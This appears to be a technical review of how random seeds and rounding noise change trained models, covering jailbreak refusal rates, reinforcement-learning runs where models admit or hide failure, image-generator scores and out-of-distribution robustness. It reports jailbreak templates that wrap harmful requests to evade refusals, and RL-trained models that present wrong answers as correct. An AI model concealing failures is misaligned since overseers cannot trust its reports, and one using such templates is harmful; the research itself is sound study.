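Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes several training runs for each dataset. The models they chose have about one billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Runs on the same dataset differ only in a seed that sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers repeated the pretraining for one of these runs twice, using its original seed, after checking that the initial weights matched the original exactly. Each repeat took about four days on eight GPUs.

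A pretrained model only continues text, so Chang and colleagues post-trained every run to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They did this four times for each run, changing only the order of the examples. Each finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. It answered every prompt 20 times, and a separate model called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave a refusal rate for each prompt. The researchers then correlated these rates between pairs of models, using Spearman's correction to remove the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

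| What two models share | Correlation for each pair of runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.981, 0.985, 0.989 | 0.985 |
| The same seed, but separate runs | 0.839, 0.842, 0.851 | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.793, 0.815, 0.833 | 0.814 |

The figures in the first row are for models built on the same run. Models from separate runs with the same seed were only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. Reusing the seed closed about 18% of the gap in correlation between the bottom and top rows.

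Even 18% may be too high, because the lowest figure in the bottom row, 0.793, comes from two runs that did not use the repeated seed. Comparing the original and its two reruns with each of those two runs gives six different-seed pairs, whose correlations average 0.824. Against that baseline, sharing the seed adds 0.020 instead of 0.030, or about 12% of the way to a shared run. On 1,774 harmless prompts, the same-seed pairs were less alike than the different-seed pairs, at 0.819 compared with 0.851. The published margins of error account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between so few runs could be chance.

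Correlations above 0.8 partly reflect the prompts themselves, because nearly all models refuse some prompts and nearly all comply with others. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how hard each request and each kind of wrapping was and subtract both effects. The gap in correlation between models from one run and models from different seeds then widened from 0.210 to 0.525.

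Across 25 datasets, the researchers looked at prompts that one model answered, rather than refused, at least nine times in ten. A second model from the same pretraining run did the same on 75.0% of them, and a model from a different seed on 60.9%. Changing the data as well as the seed lowered the figure only slightly, to 58.7%.

To find out whether the initial weights or the data order mattered more, the researchers trained two more models. One combined the initial weights of the first run with the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. Pairs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822 in both cases, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. With so few runs, this test could not have detected an effect as small as 0.02.

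The hardware doesn't seem to explain the result either. The original run used different GPUs and software from the reruns, but the two reruns used the same hardware and software and still correlated at only 0.851 with each other. That is 0.011 higher than the first rerun's correlation with the original, a difference within the margin of error.

Relying on WildGuard's labels is a weakness of the study because WildGuard often misclassifies refusals as compliance. Across all 25 datasets, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time according to its labels, but 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. The researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves and still found that models from the same run agreed more than models from different seeds, but this check did not include the same-seed reruns.

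### What remains of the seed in the weights

In a short test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from the same seed. After a single step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs, and the overall distance was 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. By step 100 the distance had grown nearly 8,000-fold, to about 2%. Using two machines with the same type of GPU instead of one made almost no difference. The differences appeared later in the training log, which prints only four digits. The size of the gradient first differed there at steps 4 to 6, depending on the pair of runs, and the loss at steps 7 to 26.

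The researchers measured weight distance relative to the size of one run's weights. If two weight vectors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, this distance is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

For unrelated directions $c$ is about 0, so the distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The measurements for different seeds almost exactly match this value:

| Model | Point in training | Same seed | Different seeds |
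|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | step 1,250 of 38,157 | 1.12 and 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 1 billion weights | final step | 1.32 and 1.34 | 1.42 |

The lower figure in each row compares two reruns on the same hardware, and the higher one compares a rerun with the original. After 3% of its training, the smaller model was already about 80% as far from its rerun as from a run with another seed. For the larger model, this ratio was 85% after 2,500 steps and about 94% at the end of training.

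Sharing a seed leaves little similarity between runs in either their final weights or their behaviour, but the similarity is easier to detect in the weights. The final weights of the original and its first rerun had a cosine similarity of 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for runs with different seeds. With a billion weights, a value as high as 0.110 would almost never occur by chance. In behaviour, same-seed pairs differ from different-seed pairs by about as much as different-seed pairs differ from one another.

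Weight distance is a much poorer measure of how alike the models are. Runs with different seeds have practically unrelated weights, yet their refusal rates correlate at 0.814. Sharing a dataset accounts for little of that similarity, since models trained on different data still correlate at 0.779 on average.

The reruns' differences in behavior did not show up in aggregate metrics. Their average losses on held-out text were 2.649 and 2.652, compared with 2.655 for the three DataDecide runs. Changing the seed normally shifts this loss by about 0.0125. On ten standard benchmarks, the reruns averaged 58.1% and 57.8%, and the DataDecide runs averaged 57.9%.

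### Recognising a run from fifty prompts

Refusal rates are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took 75 runs, three for each of 25 datasets, and post-trained each one twice. They then tried to pair the two models from each run by matching each model in the second set to the one in the first with the most similar refusal rates. Using all the prompts, they matched all 75 correctly. Using 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time on average, compared with 1 in 75 for guessing.

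Identifying the dataset was much harder. The researchers matched models from a held-out run to the correct one of the 25 datasets in 24 of 50 cases, even when they used every prompt.

All 75 runs had different datasets or seeds, so the test did not include distinguishing a run from its same-seed rerun. The correlations suggest that this would be possible. In the main experiment, the least similar pair of models from one run correlated at 0.962, and the most similar pair from separate runs with the same seed correlated at 0.861. The method requires access to another model built on the same run, and Chang and colleagues tested it with only one post-training recipe.

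### Repeating only the post-training

Numerical noise had almost no effect on refusals when it entered after pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models twice, using the same pretrained weights and the same seeds. Between the two runs, they changed how the software divided the work among GPUs, which altered the order and grouping of the sums. The refusal rates of the old and new versions correlated at 0.9999 after correction, so the versions were as alike as two sets of answers from a single model.

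The weights of the two versions were 8.97 apart on average, about a quarter of the 34.6 that a new post-training seed produced. This resembles the result of Kwok and colleagues, who found no barrier between the final networks when they made tiny changes to image classifiers at the start of fine-tuning.

### Changing the micro-batch in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, another kind of post-training, gave the opposite result in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a model attempts problems and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to combine four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program checks the answer and rewards only correct solutions.

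Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to say when it had failed. Its 1,000 training examples included 135 honest reports of failure. The reinforcement learning neither rewarded nor penalised such admissions directly, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model would keep making them.

Each of the 300 training steps used 32 attempts, eight at each of four problems. Feng and colleagues changed only how the GPU split these attempts into micro-batches. If $h_i$ is the contribution of attempt $i$, added up over all its tokens, the gradient for a step is

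$$g = \frac{1}{32 \times 1024}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h_i,$$

where 1,024 is the maximum length of an attempt. Micro-batches only group the terms of this sum, and in exact arithmetic grouping doesn't matter.

The fixed divisor is needed because averaging over the tokens in each micro-batch would make the split change what the model learned. Suppose one attempt had 100 tokens and another had 300. If they were processed together, each token would have a weight of 1/400. If they were processed separately and the results averaged, each token would have a weight of 1/200 in the short attempt and 1/600 in the long one. Feng and colleagues ruled out other such effects by using micro-batches of equal size, comparing rewards within each group of eight attempts before splitting them, and leaving dropout off.

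The six possible splits gave these results, with one run each:

| Attempts per micro-batch | Micro-batches per step | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 1 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

The admission rate is the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledges that it failed. In the other failed attempts, it stops without comment or presents a wrong answer as correct. The researchers measured both rates on 480 answers per model. With nearly 300 failures in each set, random variation in the answers would typically shift an admission rate by about three percentage points, far too little to explain a range from 18.6% to 84.8%.

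Numerical noise had about as much effect as new seeds. Across the six splits, the standard deviation was 25 points for admissions and 5 points for problems solved. When Feng and colleagues kept the split fixed and trained with 20 different seeds, the standard deviations were 18.5 and 4.7 points. Six runs give only a rough estimate, so the larger value for admissions is weak evidence that noise had the larger effect.

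The researchers also confirmed that nothing except the arithmetic varied. When they repeated one configuration five times across two machines with B200 GPUs, the records matched bit for bit. Runs with different splits produced identical attempts in the first step and diverged only after their weights had changed. From the same starting state, two splits produced updates that differed by 1.9%.

The optimiser, Adam, may partly explain why a rounding difference had such a large effect. It lets even a weight whose gradient is almost zero take a normal-sized step, and rounding may determine the direction of that step.

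Changing the GPU had a similar effect. A run on B200 GPUs ended with an admission rate of 78.7%, while its counterpart on H200s ended with a rate of 20.4%, though both solved similar shares of the problems. Here even the first attempts differed, because rounding affects text generation as well as the gradients.

The table has one run per split, which is too few to show that small micro-batches make a model less honest. A fair test would need several seeds for each split, because repeating a configuration with the same seed would only reproduce the same run.

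The measurement also depends on wording, since the main detector searches for phrases such as "unable to find". It agreed with a human reviewer on 80 of 97 answers. With the broadest detector, the standard deviation across the 20 seeds fell from 18.5 points to 11.3, so part of the apparent variation was in how models phrased an admission.

The admission rate was far less stable than accuracy usually is, even though both are aggregate metrics. When a model stops admitting mistakes, its answers to many prompts change in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out the way a classifier's errors mostly do.

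### Training on the model's own answers

In pretraining, two runs from the same seed train on the same text at every step, even after their weights differ. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts it has just generated, so once two runs generate different attempts, they also learn from different data.

A tiny difference in the weights can change what a language model writes. The model picks each token by comparing its probabilities with a random number. Suppose one run gives a token a probability of 0.5000, the other gives it 0.5001, and both use the random number 0.50005. Only the second run produces that token, and the two attempts can then diverge, reach different answers and earn different rewards.

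A training step involves up to 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 such choices. If the probabilities differed by one part in 10,000 each time, about three choices per step would be different.

Feng and colleagues tested how much this randomness matters in the middle of training. They saved the complete state of a run at step 150 or 240, restored it ten times, and changed only the random numbers used for later attempts. The problems and their order stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of the model writing different attempts. The differences between these runs come from seed noise rather than numerical noise.

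In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten continuations ended with admission rates ranging from 11.2% to 88.0%. Four of the eight tests tracked a meaningless phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across all eight was 10 percentage points.

In the most extreme case, the share of problems solved also varied, from 46% to 72% on a separate set of 100 problems. The scores of ten equally good models would typically span about 15 points by chance, so the continuations probably differed in ability.

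The reward scheme may also explain the variation between runs. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, training makes every token of the failed ones less likely, including any honest admission at the end. Training discouraged admissions in all 517 such groups of attempts that Feng and colleagues examined. But when they removed this penalty in 20 runs, the variation between runs did not detectably shrink, and the models solved about 6 percentage points fewer problems.

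Across the 20 seeds, the standard deviation of the admission rate rose from 6.1 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, while the average stayed between 63% and 71%. A run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its rank at step 300. Step 300 is therefore an arbitrary stopping point. Three of the runs that continued to step 600 had almost stopped making admissions that the main detector could recognise.

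### Habits that training leaves open

Feng and colleagues argue that admissions of failure vary because the reward doesn't determine them, and that any other habit training doesn't determine should vary too. They tested this with an unrelated phrase, "Thanks for the question." In one experiment, half of the initial training examples contained the phrase, chosen without regard to whether the answer was right. After reinforcement learning with 20 different seeds, the models used it in anywhere from 0% to 90% of their answers.

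In a second experiment, every prompt ended with a marker, A or B, and the examples used the phrase after A but never after B. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either experiment, so an explicit rule was enough to make use of the same phrase reproducible.

How clearly the rule is stated can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained models to end failed attempts with one of four fixed sentences. Two were admissions and two were nonsense about roses and a copper kettle. All four were linked to failure in the same way, but their standard deviations across 20 runs ranged from 8.8 points for the kettle sentence to 22.9 for one of the admissions. The wording seems to matter too, but nobody has explained how.

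These experiments varied the seeds, as did most of the tests on other models:

| Model | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0.0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with PPO | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% |

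The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The contrast between admissions and problem-solving is clearest in the two smallest models. In the larger ones, the solve rate also varied a lot. The 32-billion-weight model was prompted to admit failure rather than trained to do so.

The models in the other rows were trained with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Admissions varied much less under PPO, though still about 3.5 times as much as the solve rate. Feng and colleagues do not attribute the smaller spread to the algorithm, because the PPO models also solved fewer problems.

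Some models showed no such instability, at least in sets of three runs. Phi-4 admitted failure consistently while its solve rate varied, and a distilled version of Qwen changed little. Gemma-2-2B did not show the wide variation either.

The evidence on numerical noise alone comes from only two models, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained in four runs that used different hardware and numbers of GPUs, and its admission rates were 12.5%, 53.3%, 87.4% and 93.3%. Training in these runs also penalised long answers.

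### An image-quality score that hardly moved

Numerical noise had little effect on an image generator's score on the usual measure of quality. *The FID Lottery* reports 24 training runs of SiT-B/2, a model that turns random noise into pictures. All the runs used the same initial weights, data order and training noise for 400,000 steps, so they differed only in rounding.

The score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers called features. FID compares the average $m$ and the covariance $S$ of these features for 50,000 generated pictures ($g$) with those for real ones ($r$):

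$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_g - m_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(S_g + S_r - 2\,(S_g S_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower scores are better, and models of this kind averaged 34.7. The table shows how much the score varied between trained models and between sets of pictures generated by the same model.

| Training runs | Standard deviation between models | Standard deviation between sets from one model |
|---|---|---|
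| 24 runs, numerical noise only | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| 25 runs, all seeds varied | 0.438 | 0.137 |

Numerical noise produced about a tenth of the standard deviation that new seeds did, or about 1% of the variance. Even 0.047 probably overstates the difference between the models. In the paper's standard set-up, each model's score is averaged over ten sets of pictures, and if those sets were drawn independently for each model, the random choice of pictures alone would give a standard deviation of $0.119/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.038$.

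The weights differed by 5–6% of their size, and by 33% in one run. That run's score was at most 0.22 from the average, because a larger gap would have pushed the standard deviation of the 24 runs above 0.047.

*The FID Lottery* concludes that numerical noise is not a meaningful source of variation in FID. The models could still produce different pictures from the same starting noise, because FID depends only on the average and covariance of the whole set of pictures. If two models received the same 50,000 samples of starting noise and produced the same 50,000 pictures in a shuffled order, almost every sample would lead to a different picture, but the FID would be identical.

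A 2024 study by Huijie Zhang and colleagues, which the paper cites, gives some reason to expect similar pictures. It found that separately trained generators of this kind turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. New seeds still shift FID by more than 1%, because the score can change with differences too small for people to see. Neither similar nor different FID scores therefore establish how alike two models' pictures are. To find that out, researchers would have to give two reruns the same starting noise and compare the pictures one by one.

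### Where the results conflict

The effect of numerical noise ranges from almost nothing to as much as the effect of changing the seed. In the results below, higher correlations mean that the models are more alike, and higher standard deviations mean that they differ more.

| Training repeated | Measure | Numerical noise only | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of a language model | Correlation of refusal rates | 0.844 | 0.814 |
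| Post-training on fixed examples | Correlation of refusal rates | 0.9999 | 0.985 |
| Reinforcement learning | Standard deviation of admissions | 25 points | 18.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning | Standard deviation of problems solved | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| Training of an image generator | Standard deviation of FID | 0.047 | 0.438 |

The image generator's results are hard to reconcile with those of Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, whose accuracy varied almost as much from rounding alone as from new seeds. After 400,000 steps, numerical noise still had only a tenth of the effect of a new seed on the generator, although Jordan's results suggest that long training should make the two effects more similar. The use of an aggregate metric can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy is also an aggregate metric.

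One possible reason is that these generators' weights stayed close together. They ended 5–6% apart, while the language models that Chang and colleagues pretrained from one seed ended 132–134% apart, close to the distance between unrelated runs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because *The FID Lottery* measured a running average of the weights, which smooths out recent fluctuations. But a gap that large suggests that rounding differences grew much less in the image generators, though nobody has established why.

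The two post-training results also seem to conflict. Both start from a pretrained model, but rounding left refusals unchanged in Chang and colleagues' study and completely changed the rate of admissions in Feng and colleagues' study. On-policy sampling probably explains the difference. Chang and colleagues used fixed examples, so their reruns learned from the same text, while Feng and colleagues' models learned from text they generated themselves, which could differ between runs.

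However, the behaviours also differ in how they arose, since the fixed examples directly taught the models to refuse, whereas the reinforcement learning did not reward admissions. The neutral-phrase experiments suggest that habits without a clear rule are less stable. If the micro-batch experiment were repeated with a fixed, prewritten set of attempts and admissions still varied as widely, on-policy sampling could not be the cause.

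## Tests on data unlike the training data

Two runs that are equally accurate on data like their training data may differ much more on out-of-distribution data. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs with different seeds, so applying it to runs that differ only in numerical noise is an inference.

### A hundred models with the same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

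The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. On other MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and churn between two models averaged 6.9%. The researchers then used HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts instead of grammar. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. It fails on this pair:

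- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

In some test pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, so the first does not imply the second. One model got all of these pairs wrong, and another got 66% right.

| Test pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
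| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The last three rows are among the five kinds of pair that make up the third row. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

The standard deviation between models on the swapped pairs was 17 points, too large for chance to explain. With an average accuracy of 19%, independent errors on even 100 such pairs would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points. A greater overall tendency to answer "not implied" doesn't explain the better models' scores either, because it would have lowered their accuracy where the shortcut works, and every model scored at least 93% there.

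The models seem to have learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the 100 models used grammatical features, while others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into loss basins, they got almost the same two groups.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always separate runs, however. Nearly all the models failed on passive sentences, so their accuracies there differed by only four points.

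### Several solutions that fit the training data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Because these models do about equally well, an arbitrary detail such as the random seed can determine which one the procedure returns.

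Underspecification causes some runs to fail on data unlike the training data, while others don't. In a more familiar kind of failure, a model learns the wrong rule because that rule works on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helps predict the label in the training data, so all accurate runs should learn to use it and fail in the same way without it.

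Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let $S$, $I$ and $R$ be the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people in a population of $N$. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data therefore reveal this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

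Suppose infections grow at 0.2 per day. An epidemic model with transmission rate $\beta = 0.3$ and infectious period $D = 10$ days fits this growth perfectly, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days. But the standard formula for the peak share of people infected at once, $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, gives 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

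Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so even more combinations of weights can fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks with random first-layer weights. They found a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another network with different random weights and the same error on unshifted inputs.

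### More mistakes or a different rule

Models make more mistakes on unfamiliar data, which gives two runs more chances to disagree. Two models that guessed at random among 100 classes would disagree on 99% of inputs without having learned anything. High churn on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't by itself show that two runs learned different rules.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model with different seeds, checked that accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, and then ran stress tests. A stress test can compare subgroups, use data from a shifted distribution, or alter individual inputs in ways that shouldn't change the answer. The researchers asked how much the stress test results varied, whether accuracy on ordinary data predicted them, and whether the differences were systematic.

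Fifty ResNet-50 models were trained on ImageNet and tested on distorted copies of the ImageNet test images. The last column of the table below shows the largest standard deviation that independent errors on 50,000 images could produce at each average accuracy.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Most that independent errors allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 0.19 points |
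| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 0.18 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 0.13 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 0.13 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 0.22 points |

Some runs must be better than others at recognising pixelated images in general, because the observed spread is about 13 times the limit in the last column. Lower accuracy can't explain this, since it barely changes that limit. Accuracy on the original images did not detectably predict which runs were better on the pixelated ones.

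On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, lower accuracy explains much more of the increase in churn. Churn was 50.9%, compared with 16.0% on ImageNet, and the error rate rose from 24.1% to 74.1%. Churn grew almost in proportion to the error rate, with a churn-to-error ratio of 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. Part of the increase comes from the choice of classes, because churn was already 24.5% on ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes that the two sets share.

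Some runs were still systematically better on ObjectNet, but only slightly, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if the same errors were scattered at random among the models. Random scattering would produce a spread as large as the observed one only 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet, compared with 20% on ImageNet. Runs can therefore disagree on half of all images and be almost equally accurate, even when their accuracy differs widely on another test.

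Jordan measured the systematic part directly by estimating how much the true accuracy of his 1,000 ImageNet models varied on five image distributions.

| Images | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet test set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected to match ImageNet) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
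| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 points |

The variance between runs was 58 times as large on drawings as on the ordinary test set. Even so, a typical run's accuracy on drawings was only about a quarter of a percentage point above or below average. D'Amour and colleagues' runs differed nearly ten times as much on pixelated images, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar data.

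A run's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar data also barely predicts its accuracy on another. Jordan found the strongest correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain sketch-like pictures, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For every other pair of image sets, the figure was below 1%. A developer therefore can't pick a run that handles unfamiliar data well in general by comparing runs on one unfamiliar dataset.

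### Medical images and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights at that stage, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

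AUC varied more across the ten models on the new camera's images than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, and a smaller test set would by itself increase the variation. After allowing for the difference in size, the researchers found that chance would produce a gap this large only 0.7% of the time. Two of the models also gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on images from the new camera. These results are good evidence that the runs differed, but ten models and one new camera are too few to estimate well how much runs usually differ.

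In the same paper, ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. Random groups of the same size, made by shuffling the skin-type labels, often varied just as much, so small group size could explain much of the extra variation. The variation looked systematic for only one of the four skin types tested, with a 3% probability of arising by chance. This evidence is weak because four tests give four opportunities for such a result.

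Models with similar test scores can differ widely in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large BERT model five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For all 100 models, the correlation between these scores and human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a woman is walking" as closer than "a man is walking" to sentences about professions that employ many women. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

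### Recent evidence on robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied mathematical guarantees about small changes to an image. For a given image $x$ and tolerance $\epsilon$, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

meaning that the label $f(x)$ stays the same however the pixels change, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeds.

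Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets with different seeds on MNIST's handwritten digits and tried to certify 100 test images for each. Accuracy averaged 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If the models were equally robust and the results on the 100 images were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points, so nearly all of this variation reflects differences between the models. Models that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of 0.986.

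The contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 exaggerates the difference between the two measures. Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which kept the accuracies close together. Certified robustness is also very sensitive to $\epsilon$. Its average fell from 81.6% at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3% at $\epsilon = 0.008$, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A difference of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a change in $\epsilon$ of about 0.001, roughly a seventh of its value.

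Results varied less on a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six tolerances, not much above the limit for independent results on 100 images, and 11.8 points at the sixth. The verifier stopped after five minutes, so a failed proof does not mean that a harmful change exists, and some of the variation may reflect how easy each model is to analyse. These tests also use slightly altered versions of familiar images instead of images from a new source.

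Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's finding of nearly equal true accuracy extends to certified robustness. Their MNIST results support this doubt, because the same differences appear in both halves of the test images and so would not disappear with a larger sample of digits.

Three other papers from 2026 report greater variation on unfamiliar data, although none was mainly about this question:

- *Sherpa* (2026) trained a language model to teach other models. The standard deviation of the students' test accuracy was 1.6 points on familiar material and 2.6 on unfamiliar material.
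- *PETR* (2026) adapted a model that links images with text. Across 11 datasets, the standard deviation was at most 0.40 points on classes used in training. On new classes it reached 1.93 points for one dataset and stayed at or below 0.73 for the rest.
- *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to estimate how uncertain it is. Scores varied more between seeds as the test data became less like the training data.

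The first two papers used three seeds each, and the third used five. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by about half its true value.

### From seeds to rounding

Underspecification alone does not make a model sensitive to rounding. Suppose a model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. Every simple gradient step then changes both weights by the same amount, so training can change their sum but not their difference.

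On the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the score is $w_1 - w_2$, so it depends entirely on the starting weights. A new seed could change the score from 3 to −3, but a rounding-sized change in one starting weight would change it by only that small amount. Training must also amplify numerical noise for it to lead to a different solution.

Deep networks often amplify numerical noise. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change produced almost as much churn as a new seed. If numerical noise and a new seed lead to the same range of final models, they should also cause the same variation on unfamiliar data. Churn on familiar data can't establish that the ranges are the same, though it is consistent with it. Runs with the same seed share their initial weights, so, as in the two-clue example, they might end up with similarities that only unfamiliar inputs would reveal.

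The inference is weakest for fine-tuning, the kind of training McCoy and colleagues studied. Kwok and colleagues found no loss barriers when they made tiny changes at the start of fine-tuning an image classifier. BERT was less stable in some of their tests, so numerical noise might still affect its results on HANS.

There is some direct evidence that rounding can determine behaviour that training does not specify. In Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, rounding greatly changed how often models admitted failure. Qian and colleagues found that fixed-seed runs differed systematically in how they treated men and women. Both results came from tests on data similar to the training data.

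No study appears to have tested same-seed reruns on both familiar and shifted data to compare the results. The closest is Chang and colleagues' experiment with jailbreak prompts, where reruns of pretraining differed almost as much as runs with new seeds. They removed prompts that overlapped with the models' post-training data, but that data still contained other jailbreaks, so the test prompts were new examples of a familiar kind.

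Such differences could matter for safety testing. Of 91 templates for wrapping a harmful request, the same one worked best against both models in only 27% of pairs pretrained with different seeds, compared with 67% of pairs built on the same pretraining run. A shared seed raised the correlation between refusal rates only slightly, so rerunning pretraining with the same seed might change the best template nearly as often as changing the seed does.

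A practical way to test the inference would be to repeat McCoy and colleagues' experiment with every seed fixed, so that only rounding varies between runs. Researchers could fine-tune BERT 100 times and compare the range of accuracies on HANS with the original 0% to 66%.

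## Trials of methods that reduce disagreement between runs

Methods that make training runs agree either remove the noise, so that every run does exactly the same arithmetic, or leave the noise in and make the trained model less sensitive to it.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried the first approach on a 32-layer ResNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10 five times per setting:

| What the runs had in common | Churn on CPUs | Churn on GPUs |
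|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Data order and augmentation | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 3.7% |

With both fixed, the CPU runs had identical weights after 10,000 steps. The GPU runs still had numerical noise, and their weights diverged within 100 steps.

### Fixing the order of addition

GPUs can also repeat their results exactly if they run deterministic kernels, which are GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. *DASH* reports that this slows most operations in a language model only slightly, because a single group of cores usually does each sum. The backward pass of attention is an exception. In FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, each group of cores has to wait for its turn to add to a shared gradient, which lowers the throughput of this pass by up to 37.9%.

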